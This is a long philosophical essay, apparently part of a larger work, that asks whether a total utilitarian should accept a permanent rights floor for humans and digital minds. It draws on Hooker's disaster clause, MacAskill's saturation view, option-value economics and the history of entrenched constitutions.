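A rule that everyone must consent to the use of space loses nearly as much value as a permanent ban. Some environmentalists think that humanity should leave most of the universe untouched, and Baum and Owe discuss the view that natural processes have moral value even where nothing lives. They doubt that this outweighs the good of creating life there, but under a rule of unanimous consent, a single group that disagreed with them could stop everything. If 100 groups are each independently 99% likely to consent, the chance that they all do is about 37%, so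 the expected loss is 63% of attainable value. That is more than any floor can be worth if *p* is 50%. With 1,000 groups, the chance of unanimous consent is about one in 23,000.

Giving each group control of its own share of space would lose much less value. If one group in a hundred left its share empty, the loss would be 1%. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under an equal division, many people would have no use for their share, and some might waste it or use it to do harm. Letting owners trade their shares would reduce the waste, but not necessarily the harm.

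The welfare lost by guaranteeing equal votes is harder to estimate, because a vote has almost no effect until someone uses it. Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds would soon be the overwhelming majority and could vote to change the property system. They suggest that anyone who copies themselves should share their vote with the copies. A total utilitarian does not care who governs for its own sake, but she has reason to worry if digital minds could outvote humans on everything, because they could abolish the human floor. She also has reason to worry if only humans could vote, because a tiny minority would then decide how almost everyone lives.

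The five guarantees on the sample floor also have very different costs, depending on whom they cover:

| Guarantee | Cost if it covers only the humans now alive | Cost if it also covers every digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Small | Could grow without limit if every copy must be kept running |
| Freedom from torture | Almost nothing | Probably negative, because it prevents suffering |
| Minimum of resources | Shrinks as wealth grows | Grows with the number of claimants |
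| Freedom of thought | Almost nothing | Small, unless it includes control of large resources |
| Bar on forced alteration | Almost nothing | Could be very large if it forbids designing new minds |

Shulman and Bostrom expect strong economic pressure to erase old digital minds and run better ones on the same hardware. A guarantee that no mind is ever switched off would prevent this, and claims on hardware would accumulate forever. A guarantee that let owners pause and store a mind would use far fewer resources, though the mind would have no well-being while stored.

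The bar on forced alteration needs careful wording. Shulman and Bostrom point out that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences, since there may be no natural default to leave alone. If the bar covered those choices, it would amount to a ban on creating digital minds. A bar that protects a mind only once it exists would avoid this.

### Guarantees that raise the total

Freedom from torture is the one guarantee that a total utilitarian should want to extend as widely as possible. The technology that allows super-beneficiaries could also produce misery very efficiently, and Shulman and Bostrom think any compromise should prevent this, even if humans have to give something up. Such misery could easily occur if owners may do whatever they like with digital minds, as they now may with ordinary software.

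Suppose a civilisation uses 99% of its resources to support happy minds and 1% to run minds that suffer. If the suffering is as intense as the happiness, total welfare is 98% of what it could be. A ban on the suffering would raise it to 99%, even if the civilisation left the other 1% unused. If the suffering were 99 times as intense, it would cancel out all the happiness, and the ban would raise total welfare from zero to 99%.

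Enforcing such a ban might be expensive, because inspectors would have to find out what is running on many computers and whether it can suffer. But a total utilitarian could justify spending a lot on them. In the second case, the ban would increase total welfare even if enforcement took half of all resources. A ban that covered only humans would be easy to enforce, but would miss nearly all the suffering.

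Taking suffering into account also changes the test for other guarantees, because a bad future may be much worse than an empty one. If a bad future is worth −*m*, on a scale where the best is worth 1, a floor is worthwhile when *d* is greater than *pc*/(1 − *c* + *m*). Suppose a floor gives up half the value of a good future, and the chance of a good future without it is 50%. If bad futures are worth nothing, the floor must raise that chance to 100% just to break even. If a bad future is as bad as the best one is good, an increase of about 17 percentage points is enough, and if it is ten times as bad, about 2.4 points is enough. A total utilitarian who fears futures of mass suffering can therefore justify guarantees that give up much more value, provided that they make those futures less likely.

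### If twice the resources are not worth twice as much

All these calculations assume that twice the resources can produce twice the value. This follows from total utilitarianism if people can always use more resources to create more good lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views like this linear, and compare them with bounded views, on which the total value of the future approaches a ceiling.

A ceiling on value changes almost nothing if it applies to the universe as a whole. The universe is so large that it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, and ours can make only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to resources.

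The result is very different if the ceiling applies to the difference that our own civilisation makes. Suppose one star system full of happy people gets halfway to the ceiling, so that *x* systems are worth *x*/(*x* + 1). If there are 100 billion stars in each of 20 billion galaxies, a floor that takes half the stars reduces attainable value by about one part in 2 × 10²¹. Equal stipends and generous reserves then reduce that value by almost nothing.

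But the badness of suffering may also have a ceiling. If one star system full of suffering also gets halfway to that ceiling, a civilisation that fills every other system with happiness still loses half its value because of that one. The ban on torture would then matter far more than almost any decision about how to share resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think bounded views of this kind have serious problems. They tentatively suggest that people unsure which view is right should give linear views more weight when choosing between futures that are all better than extinction. If so, the costs calculated on linear assumptions are still the best guide. A strict total utilitarian has to use them in any case, because total utilitarians don't think additional good lives are worth less and less.

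MacAskill proposes another departure from the total view in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft he expects to revise. He is bothered that, on almost every existing theory, the best future contains endless copies of whichever mind is happiest for the resources it uses. On his view, the value of an experience also depends on how many similar experiences exist. He compares the possible kinds of experience to a colour wheel. Each happy experience lights up its own part of the wheel, but further copies add less and less light.

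His simplified version has nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid. Most kinds light up their own square and its neighbours, and a square that receives *x* units of well-being has a brightness of *x*/(*x* + 1). Suppose endless copies of one mind occupy the middle of the top row. They light up six squares, so their total value approaches 6 but never exceeds it. Then add humans in the middle of the bottom row, with 18 units of well-being between them, or 3 for each of the six squares they light. Three of those squares were dark, and each now has a brightness of 0.75. The total rises from about 6 to about 8.25, while giving the copies another 18 units would have added almost nothing.

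On this view, a reserve for human lives could raise the value of the future. But the size of that gain depends on the grid being tiny. MacAskill thinks a realistic grid would need at least trillions of trillions of squares, so human experiences would cover only a minute part of it. He also suggests that value would rise almost in proportion to well-being until there were an enormous number of near-copies. In a small civilisation, a reserve would then lose about as much value as a total utilitarian expects. It would do much better than that only in a civilisation that had filled galaxies with similar minds.

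The view may also weaken the ban on torture. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding victims to a world that already has a huge number of similar ones makes it hardly any worse. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and regards his view's difficulties with very bad worlds as the strongest argument against it. If suffering doesn't saturate, its badness can grow without limit while the value of happiness cannot, and preventing the worst futures becomes more important than almost anything else.

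### If the best futures are rare

So far, a "good future" has meant a single outcome that either happens or doesn't. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most futures that seem wonderful would achieve only a small part of the value that was possible. In one of their models, a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Because one low factor makes the whole product low, the average future achieves only about 3% of the maximum, and even a future better than 99.9% of the others achieves about 48%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake that the model has no futures of negative value.

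The model makes vetoes riskier, but it doesn't change the proportional loss from a reserve. A reserve that takes 0.01% of resources reduces the value produced by other uses by 0.01%, whether people use the rest well or badly. Vetoes are riskier because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others. Suppose there are 1,000 possible uses, of which 999 produce 1 unit of value and one produces 1,000. A rule that forbids only the best use loses 99.9% of the achievable value. Future societies might easily adopt a rule like that, perhaps because the best use seemed unnatural to them.

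MacAskill's comparison of survival with quality applies to floors too, so the test has to include both. He and Guive Assadi argue similarly in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* against simply maximising the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Suppose a floor raises the chance of survival from 50% to 60%, but its restrictions reduce the quality of the future from 10% of the best possible to 8%. Expected value falls from 5% to 4.8%, so the floor does harm even though it makes survival more likely. Another floor might leave the chance of survival unchanged and take a tenth of all resources, but raise the quality of what people do with the rest from 10% to 12.5%. Expected value would then rise from 5% to about 5.6%.

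Freedom of thought is the guarantee most likely to improve quality in this way, because people who can criticise their own values are more likely to notice that they have missed something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill list unreflective values as one of the mistakes that the first generation with enough power could make permanent. But they also think a society would have to aim deliberately at a near-best future to reach it. People who are free to think for themselves may never agree on what to aim at, and a total utilitarian would have to count that against the guarantee.

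## Whether enormous stakes justify breaking the rule

A total utilitarian might accept a rights floor because it reduces total welfare only slightly on average, and then face one occasion when breaking a guarantee would save everyone alive or allow trillions of happy people to exist. Rule-consequentialists handle such occasions with the disaster clause, a rule in Hooker's ideal code that requires people to break other rules when this is necessary to prevent a disaster.

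### Two rules about doing good

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that the best code includes a rule about preventing disasters that overrides the others. People who always keep to bans on violence, theft, lying and promise-breaking will sometimes allow a disaster they could have prevented, so a code that told them to break the ban in those cases would have better results. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, counts this explanation in favour of rule consequentialism, because other views on which constraints can give way lack a similar one.

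How bad an outcome must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. Woodard quotes Hooker's scale, on which a small disaster justifies breaking a small promise, a larger one justifies stealing, and a much larger one justifies seriously injuring innocent people. Of the guarantees in the sample floor, survival, freedom from torture and the bar on forced alteration would all be near the top of this scale. The minimum of resources would be lower, at least for short interruptions, so a much less severe epidemic would justify delaying someone's guaranteed income than would justify torturing anyone.

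Hooker warns that a commitment to preventing disasters "must not be confused" with a commitment to maximising the good. Suppose you left work early yesterday and your boss asks whether you did. Nobody could find out if you lied, and a lie would avoid some tension between you. Lying might produce slightly more good, but there is no disaster to prevent, so you should tell the truth. Hooker's code also contains a general rule about doing good for others, but that rule doesn't override the bans. If it did, people would again have to protect themselves from anyone who thought that harming them was for the best.

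Hooker therefore has a weak rule to do good and an overriding rule to prevent disasters. For a total utilitarian, it matters a great deal which rule covers creating happy lives.

### Where a disaster begins

Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, discusses an example by the philosopher Leonard Kahn. A demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie, and he should still lie if the number is 7,999,999. But if we subtract Londoners one at a time, we seem bound to reach a number at which the outcome no longer counts as a disaster. Richard Arneson, whom Kahn quotes, asks why it should be right to follow the rules into a "near disaster" if it is irrational to follow them into a disaster.

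Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, answers that the theory supplies its own boundary. An outcome counts as a disaster if allowing everyone to break the rule to prevent it would have better results, after subtracting the costs, than not allowing them to. Woollard agrees that "disaster" should mean whatever the best code treats as one, but she doesn't expect the boundary to be exact. Kahn's version of the theory leaves out the difficulty of teaching a code. People would find it hard to learn a separate number for every rule and every kind of sacrifice, and harder still to believe that one additional victim makes all the difference. Woollard therefore expects the best code to leave some hard cases in which breaking the rule is neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden, and in which regret may be more fitting than blame. (She also thinks that one Londoner facing a year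 of torture is enough to justify an ordinary lie. The puzzle works better if John has to cut off Harriet's finger.)

Exact limits are sometimes useful. Woollard says that speed limits, for example, help drivers avoid danger and make penalties fairer. She sees no similar need in John's case because few people regularly face demons. A constitutional floor is more like a speed limit, since officials have to apply it consistently to many people. A court, or a machine that enforces the text, also has to decide each case one way or the other. If the exception were vague, whoever enforced the floor would in effect decide how much protection people had.

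Eggleston (2007) raises a more general problem in *Conflicts of Rules in Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*. Hooker says that people have to use their judgement when general duties conflict, but Eggleston argues that this leaves a serious difficulty unsolved. In one example, Mike has to choose between helping to end corruption and continuing to provide a child in his family with expensive treatment. If right acts are those the best rules allow, cases that the rules don't settle are awkward for the theory.

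The disaster clause can make this worse because both options may lead to disaster. Suppose a government can stop a plague only by sealing off a city in which a hundred thousand people will then starve. The instruction to prevent disasters supports both sealing the city and keeping it open. Officials can only compare the two outcomes, as an act-consequentialist would have done from the start. The floor guides them best when one option clearly avoids disaster.

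### The dilemma

For a total utilitarian, the disaster clause seems to lead to trouble whichever way she reads it:

1. The ideal code contains a clause that overrides any guarantee when enough is at stake.
2. Either a failure to create vast numbers of happy lives can count as a disaster, or it can't.
3. If it can, the clause overrides every guarantee that stands in the way of creating those lives, and there is always some better use for protected resources.
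4. If it can't, people must respect the guarantees even when this gives up most of the value that anyone could achieve.
5. So rule-consequentialism offers her either a floor that protects nobody or a form of rule worship.

The fourth step resembles the charge of incoherence that Hooker answered with the example of Sue. Rajczi writes in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* that many philosophers long thought this charge decisive.

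Woollard's account of what "disaster" means gives rule-consequentialists a partial answer. They need to compare a code whose disaster clause is broad enough to let people break guarantees to create more lives with a code whose clause is narrower, but they don't need to settle whether the absence of happy people is "really" a disaster.

Suppose a floor reserves 0.01% of all resources for humans, and that the chance of a good future is 50% if everyone trusts the floor. The broad clause could raise the value of a good future by at most about 0.01%. But everyone who relied on a guarantee would learn that they would lose it as soon as somebody found a better use for their share. On the figures in the previous section, the broad clause does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a good future by more than about 0.005 percentage points. So the narrow clause could easily be better, even on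 total utilitarian grounds.

This floor gives up only a ten-thousandth of the attainable value, so it is also untrue that every floor gives up most of it. The charge is fair against guarantees that give up a great deal of value, such as a permanent ban on creating digital minds, but the ideal code wouldn't contain those. The remaining difficulty for a total utilitarian concerns guarantees that give up little. Once the danger has passed and nobody's trust is at stake, she could still gain a ten-thousandth of an astronomical total by breaking one.

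### How much can survival demand?

Hooker's code requires each person to make sacrifices for strangers that add up to something significant over a lifetime, but no more than that. He argues that the burden of getting everyone to accept a more demanding rule would outweigh the benefits.

Kaczmarek (2017) argues in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* that this limit fails when the disaster is human extinction. Suppose at least 10¹⁶ people could live if we survive. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would then save 100 billion lives on average, more than twelve times the number of people now alive, and the difficulty of teaching a demanding rule looks trivial by comparison.

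The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because Hooker judges a code by what happens when each new generation accepts it. If living by a harsh rule took a thousandth of the well-being out of all 10¹⁶ lives, the loss would equal 10¹³ lives, a hundred times the gain. But if only one generation of eight billion people gave up half their well-being, the loss would equal four billion lives, a twenty-fifth of the gain. Kaczmarek's argument is much stronger for large sacrifices during a short and dangerous period, such as the transition, than for permanent austerity.

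Kaczmarek doesn't think his conclusion should worry rule-consequentialists. In his view, ending persistent harms such as hunger also makes humanity better able to survive, so following the code would mostly mean doing things that improve lives anyway. He contrasts sending inspectors to a country's nuclear sites, which reduces only the nuclear risk, with feeding and clothing its poorest people, which helps them and may also make the region more stable. Ordinary people would accept a general rule about reducing such risks, and institutions would set the priorities, so individuals wouldn't have to calculate any of this themselves.

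The philosopher Hilary Greaves objected that faster development might also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Kaczmarek replies that the danger of a new technology depends more on how people handle it than on when it arrives, and that better-fed societies would handle it better. He also admits that we are "problematically clueless" about how particular efforts will affect the distant future.

His optimism is reasonable about generosity but less justified about rights. If hunger makes extinction more likely, a guaranteed minimum of resources makes it less likely, and the clause will rarely conflict with that guarantee. But this depends on how hunger happens to affect the risk. If the most efficient way to reduce the risk were to imprison a few thousand scientists or secretly alter people's beliefs, the same arithmetic would support doing so.

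Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, argues that the difficulty of teaching a moral code may limit its demands less than Hooker expects. Novice Buddhists learn that the self is a kind of illusion, and whole societies have learned to accept human sacrifice. Sauchelli grants that teaching people to favour their own generation less could be burdensome in some societies. But he thinks most liberal societies already provide the kind of education this requires, and that the danger of catastrophe may justify asking people to change. His examples should also worry defenders of rights. If parents can easily raise children to accept human sacrifice, we can't reject a code that sacrifices people on the grounds that it is hard to teach. The objection has to be what the code does to its victims and to everyone who fears becoming one.

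### When there is no future to save

Mulgan (2022), in *From Brad to worse*, tests rule consequentialism with the opposite case, an "ending world" in which human extinction is unavoidable and imminent, though not immediate. Mulgan argues that this case challenges the theory's commitment to letting people decide for themselves whether to have children.

The earlier defence of reproductive freedom was that enough people would choose to have children to keep humanity going. That defence fails in an ending world, where nobody can keep humanity going. If people are free to have children, some of those children may die in the final catastrophe or live through a miserable decline, but if everyone stops, the last adults will grow old with nobody to look after them. A code might do better with a rule that told people how many children to have, even though no astronomical future was at stake.

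Mosquera (2022), in *Rule-consequentialism, procreative freedom, and future generations*, describes a similar strain in a world that could survive. If people freely choose to have very few children, the theory cannot even ensure that humanity survives in the long run, and if they have far too many, the results are bad in other ways.

For a total utilitarian, a slow decline in population would be one of the worst things that could happen, even if nobody did anything terrible. But the disaster clause wouldn't apply, at least for a long time, because it applies only when breaking a rule is necessary. If each generation were three quarters the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would take about 56 generations, or roughly 1,700 years, to fall below a thousand. A society would have centuries to try cheaper housing, better childcare and new medicine before anyone could claim that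 survival required forced pregnancies, which would violate the ban on forcibly altering people's bodies.

### A virus and a reserve

Suppose an engineered virus will kill everyone within a year except one woman, who is immune. Laboratories in several countries agree that the only possible treatment requires tissue whose removal would kill her. She refuses, and the floor guarantees her survival.

An act-consequentialist would have the doctors operate, since one death would prevent eight billion, even before counting anyone who might live later. A rule-consequentialist reaches the same verdict through the disaster clause, because no larger disaster is possible for humanity. According to Woollard, Hooker also makes an exception to his limit on sacrifice when extreme self-sacrifice is the only way to save a significant proportion of humanity, so on his view the woman ought to volunteer. A two-level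 utilitarian would say that the case is unusual enough to call for critical thinking, which favours the operation, though she would also hope that the surgeon found it very hard to do.

Their agreement weakens when the facts are less certain. Suppose the operation has only a one-in-a-million chance of making any difference. On average it would still save 8,000 people now alive, and ten billion lives if we count Kaczmarek's 10¹⁶. An act-consequentialist who trusted these figures would go ahead. A rule-consequentialist would ask what would happen if officials could kill anyone whose death had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. Almost any government could make such a claim about almost any enemy, and very few of the claims would be true. The best clause would therefore require strong evidence as well as high stakes. A two-level utilitarian would teach the same restriction and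 distrust her own estimate of such a small chance.

Suppose that, long after the transition, a secure civilisation fills thousands of galaxies. It has kept its promise to leave 0.01% of its resources to humans, and ten billion humans live happily on that share. The same resources could support ten trillion equally happy digital minds. If the civilisation took back the humans' share, the humans would die painlessly, and nobody else would be frightened or able to retaliate.

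An act-consequentialist who is also a total utilitarian has to favour taking the reserve, because the net gain is 9.99 trillion lives. She might doubt that digital minds are conscious, but taking the reserve is still better if the probability is above one in a thousand. She can't reply that the humans would lose their lives while the new minds would only miss out on theirs, because both count equally in her total.

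A rule-consequentialist can say that taking the reserve is wrong. Creating more minds falls under Hooker's weak rule about doing good, which doesn't justify killing people. A code that treated failing to replace people with more efficient minds as a disaster would also threaten the replacements, since engineers might always design something more efficient still. But this defence depends on someone being afraid, and in the example nobody else is. Hooker's answer is that an act is wrong if the best general rule forbids it, even when the reasons for the rule don't apply, a claim that a total utilitarian finds hard to accept.

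A two-level utilitarian agrees with the act-consequentialist about which act is right and with the rule-consequentialist about how to bring people up. She would be glad if officials found taking the reserve unthinkable, since officials with that attitude do more good in most situations. But the officials here aren't hurried or under threat, and if they had checked the facts for a century, she would have little objection left except that decent people would be reluctant. So she can't honestly promise the humans that she would always want their reserve to last.

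### Writing the exception

A good disaster clause would have to allow the operation in the virus case and forbid the conversion of the reserve, and the people applying it would need to be able to tell the two cases apart.

One proposal would limit the clause to preventing losses, so that nobody may break a guarantee to bring about a gain. The virus threatens people who already exist, while the reserve would give new minds a chance to exist. Many people think this difference matters in itself, because they see no moral reason to create someone just because she would be happy. Kaczmarek rejects that view, as a total utilitarian must. He notes that his argument can be restated for people who hold it by replacing extinction with what Mulgan calls a "broken world", where resources no longer meet everyone's basic needs and each generation is worse off than the last.

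A total utilitarian can still support the restriction as a rule of evidence. Merely possible people can't fear never being born, but existing people can fear being sacrificed and can dispute claims about what threatens them. Someone can also put almost any number of possible lives into an argument, whereas the number of living people is a matter of record.

But "loss" needs a careful definition. Bostrom described each second of delay in settling space as a loss of 10²⁹ potential lives, so a lawyer could present any missed gain as a loss. The clause should cover only harm to beings who already exist, and it should set a minimum harm per victim. If 10¹⁷ digital minds each lost one second of happiness, the total would be more than three billion years, or about forty million human lifetimes. Without a minimum, a brief interruption of their pleasures could count as a disaster big enough to justify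 killing someone.

The restriction has a drawback for a total utilitarian. Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between them is far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction destroys the whole future. If only existing people count, the two wars are nearly equally bad. This hardly matters in the virus case, since eight billion deaths are enough to justify breaking the rule anyway. It matters when the threat is a small risk of extinction in a distant century. Then she has to hope that people can reduce the risk without breaking any guarantees.

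Another proposal is a very high numerical threshold, such as a billion lives. This doesn't work if possible lives count towards the threshold, because no single number would allow the operation and still protect the reserve. A threshold of a billion would allow the operation, but it would also allow converting the reserve, which would create ten thousand times that many lives. Raising it to 10¹⁴ would protect the reserve, but saving the eight billion people threatened by the virus would no longer meet it. And if the threshold applied to expected lives, anyone could reach it by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous population.

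A threshold works better combined with the other conditions. It might require a high probability, confirmed by independent experts, that at least a tenth of all existing people will otherwise die. Unlike a fixed number, a share keeps its meaning as the population grows. Arneson's question about near disasters would still apply to a threat to slightly less than a tenth. One reply is that every enforceable line leaves some cases like this, and that a vaguer line would do more harm by leaving officials free to decide for themselves. That reply succeeds only if threats just below the line are rare or people can meet them without breaking a guarantee; otherwise, the drafters have put the line in the wrong place.

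The remaining proposal is to allow no exceptions to the floor, because governments would abuse them. Judging by the earlier figures for mistaken approvals, most claims to have found a true exception are likely to be wrong. Whether that justifies a flat ban depends on how the risk of having no exception compares with the risk of abuse. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that humanity's survival will ever depend on breaking the floor, and a one-in-1,000 chance that a disaster clause will help a tyrant take permanent control. If permanent tyranny would destroy all the value of the future, the flat ban is ten times safer. If it would destroy a tenth, the two are equally risky. Nobody knows either probability, but a narrow clause with outside checks should be harder to abuse than a vague one.

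Who enforces the ban also matters. When people enforce it, a ban without written exceptions still has an unwritten one, because a doctor who could save humanity might break the law and accept the punishment. The prospect of prison would discourage most people who weren't sure. If machines enforced the text exactly, nobody could break the ban. Everyone else might die of the virus while the woman's guarantee remained intact, and humanity would end when she died.

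The argument for having no exceptions is strongest for torture, because it is very hard to construct a realistic case in which humanity's survival depends on torturing someone, and governments have often abused permission to torture. The argument is much weaker for the ban on forced alteration, since an epidemic could easily make compulsory treatment necessary, and for the minimum of resources, which a severe enough famine could make impossible to provide. Hooker's scale allows for this variation, because what counts as a disaster depends on the rule. A drafter could leave the ban on torture absolute and write narrow, checkable exceptions into the other guarantees.

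## Whether a guarantee should be permanent or open to revision

Once drafters have settled the wording of a rights guarantee, including any exceptions, they have to decide whether anyone may change it later. Allowing revision lets people fix the drafters' mistakes, but it also lets them repeal guarantees that were doing good. For a total utilitarian, permanence is better when the expected loss from bad repeals is greater than the expected loss from leaving mistakes uncorrected.

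### What the power to revise is worth

Economists have studied a similar question about land. Farmers who leave a forest standing can still clear it next year, but they can't quickly turn a field back into an old forest. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argue that this gives people an extra reason to delay clearing while they are still learning what the forest is worth. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, define option value as the gain from being able to learn about benefits that development would rule out. They prove, without assuming that anyone dislikes risk, that it is never negative.

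OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, compares clearing a forest now, preserving it forever, and preserving it now while leaving the later decision open. Leaving the decision open is never worse than preserving the forest forever, because people who wait can still choose to preserve it. A revisable guarantee seems to have the same advantage over a permanent one.

Take the bar on forced alteration of body or mind, with the transition as the first period and everything afterwards as the second. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the bar will suit later circumstances and a 20% chance that it will block something important, such as treatment for a new infection. The values for the second period might be:

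| | Bar suits circumstances (80%) | Bar is flawed (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar stays whatever happens | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| No bar | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| People find out, then choose | 100 | 80 | 96 |

If drafters had to choose once and for all, they would keep the bar, because keeping it is worth 88 and dropping it is worth 80. Letting people choose after they find out is worth 96, so the option value is 8. A permanent bar is better only if its permanence brings benefits worth more than 8 in the first period, for instance by persuading a frightened group to disarm.

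This assumes that people in the second period will learn the truth and act on it. Fisher and Hanemann's proof makes the same assumption, since their later decision-maker always picks the best option available. But people may repeal a good guarantee out of panic or to rob those it protects. Let *w* be the chance that they repeal a bar that suits circumstances, and *c* the chance that they correct one that is flawed. The revisable bar is then worth 88 + 8*c* − 16*w*. If they correct flawed bars nine times in ten, the revisable bar is better than the permanent one as long as *w* is below 45%. But if a bad repeal would lead to a tyranny worth nothing, rather than to a society worth 80, *w* has to be below 9%.

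More generally, let *f* be the chance that the guarantee is flawed, *R* the loss from repealing a good one, *K* the gain from correcting a flawed one, and *B* whatever permanence achieves in the first period. Permanence pays when

(1 − *f*)*wR* + *B* > *fcK*.

The case for permanence, like the case for refusing all exceptions, is stronger for the ban on torture than for the ban on forced alteration, because *f* is much lower for torture.

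Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what people learn doesn't depend on what they do in the first period. That may be wrong for a rights floor. A society that has never allowed an exception learns little about what exceptions would do, and according to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if it doesn't reduce people's ignorance. Several countries with slightly different floors would learn more than a world with a single floor. The little empirical work on forests also suggests that option value need not be decisive. The OECD reports a study of Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

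### Rigid constitutions

Most constitutions don't last long enough for permanence to matter. *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) reports that only 14 of the more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789 have lasted a century, and that the average predicted lifespan of a constitution is 19 years.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, trace the end of most of these constitutions to leaders who want more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader is more likely to throw out a constitution that is hard to amend. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again. Hugo Chávez, whose opponents in the legislature stood in the way of an amendment, replaced Venezuela's constitution in 1999.

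An unamendable clause can endanger the clauses around it, because people who cannot amend a constitution may replace it, and a replacement puts everything in the document at risk. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found that the text after a year of amendments correlates at 0.98 with the text before, while a replacement correlates with its predecessor at only 0.53. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment until 1838, but Bolivia had a new one by 1831.

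Elkins and colleagues expect a rigid constitution to do well when circumstances change slowly and badly when they change fast, which is a reason for caution about drafting one during the transition. But the evidence has limits, since a total utilitarian doesn't value a constitution's survival for its own sake, and letting presidents extend their terms may be the kind of revision that permanence should prevent. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* argues that the written rules are also an imperfect measure of rigidity, because political customs can make amendment much harder or easier than the text suggests. Some rigid constitutions also last, such as the American one, which Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) compare in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117.

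Norway's constitution of 1814 combines a permanent core with easy revision. Amendments may never contradict its principles or alter its "spirit", but two thirds of parliament can change a particular article if an election has taken place since the change was proposed. Norwegians have made 316 amendments, in 67 different years. Such a vague core leaves later generations plenty of room to make changes, but its vagueness means it would do little to reassure a group about to become powerless.

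### Which written rights governments respect

A guarantee can also remain in a constitution while governments ignore it, as the southern states ignored the Fifteenth Amendment. Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, report that countries whose constitutions protect unions, political parties and religious freedom tend to respect those rights better. They find no such association for free speech, freedom of movement, education, health care or the ban on torture.

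Their explanation is that unions, parties and churches have members and a strong interest in defending themselves, while a person in a police cell usually has no organisation to defend him. The same pattern appears in democracies and autocracies, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Adam Chilton Wins International Society of Public Law's Top Honor*. Even organised groups can't always stop a determined government, and the description of the book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* calls the rights they defend "speed bumps".

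This doesn't prove that a written ban on torture achieves nothing. Countries may adopt a ban because they have a history of torture, which would hide any benefit. In an earlier paper, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg tested six political rights with a method designed to reduce this bias. *Empirical Constitutional Studies*, a review of their book, finds the results credible but notes that it is hard to count violations and isolate causes.

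If they are right, anyone drafting a floor of guaranteed rights should worry less about whether a parliament could repeal the ban on torture and more about who would object when the police broke it. A right to form organisations would help, and so would inspectors whose jobs depended on finding violations. The ban may also need machines that enforce it directly, and those raise the problem of literal permanence.

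### Clauses that nobody could amend

Germany's experience is the most encouraging. In 1933 the Reichstag used the two-thirds majority required for constitutional change to let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, after the police had arrested many of the deputies who would have voted against it. The 1949 Basic Law was meant to prevent a repeat. Besides human dignity, Article 79(3) protects from amendment principles such as democracy and the rule of law, and the division of the country into states.

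German parliaments have amended the rest of the Basic Law more than sixty times. In 1993 they sharply narrowed the right to asylum, and the Constitutional Court upheld the change in 1996 because it did not count that right as part of the protected core. So the clause covers a few principles, and judges decide what they include. Another article says that the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about how much that would allow. No postwar government has openly tried to abolish the core, so nobody can tell how much of its survival is due to the clause and how much to the voters.

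The American constitution of 1787 used the same device to protect the slave trade. It barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V barred any amendment to that provision before the same date. After South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803, ships landed roughly 40,000 captives there before 1808. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could, whereas a permanent version of the clause would have prevented it from ever doing so.

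Congress later approved something close to a permanent version. In March 1861, hoping to stop southern states from seceding, it proposed an amendment under which no later amendment could give Congress the power to abolish slavery in a state. Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection to making this protection "express and irrevocable". A few states ratified it, but the Civil War cut the process short, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery instead.

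The argument from conflict would have given a total utilitarian some reason to support the 1861 proposal, which offered lasting security to a group that could otherwise start a war. The war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. But the proposal would have left nearly four million people and their descendants enslaved, and none of them had any say in it. Guarantees that result from bargaining protect those who can make threats, and permanent ones do so for as long as anyone enforces them.

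A defender of the floor can reply that it protects people from harm, while the 1861 amendment protected the power to harm others. That distinction is sound, but slaveholders described their claim as a property right. If drafters added property rights to the floor so that the weak could trade with the strong, a permanent text might also protect the ownership of conscious machines. Ginsburg and Melton mention another cautionary example, Fiji's 2013 constitution, which makes its immunity provisions unamendable.

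### Better rules through larger majorities

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport defend entrenchment for its consequences in *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013). They argue that rules that need a large majority to pass will usually be better. A bare majority can write its partisan preferences into a constitution, but a coalition of two thirds or three quarters normally has to include people who disagree about much else. Because the rule will be hard to change, its supporters also have to consider how it would affect them if they lost power. This puts them a little closer to Harsanyi's choosers, who don't know what position they will occupy.

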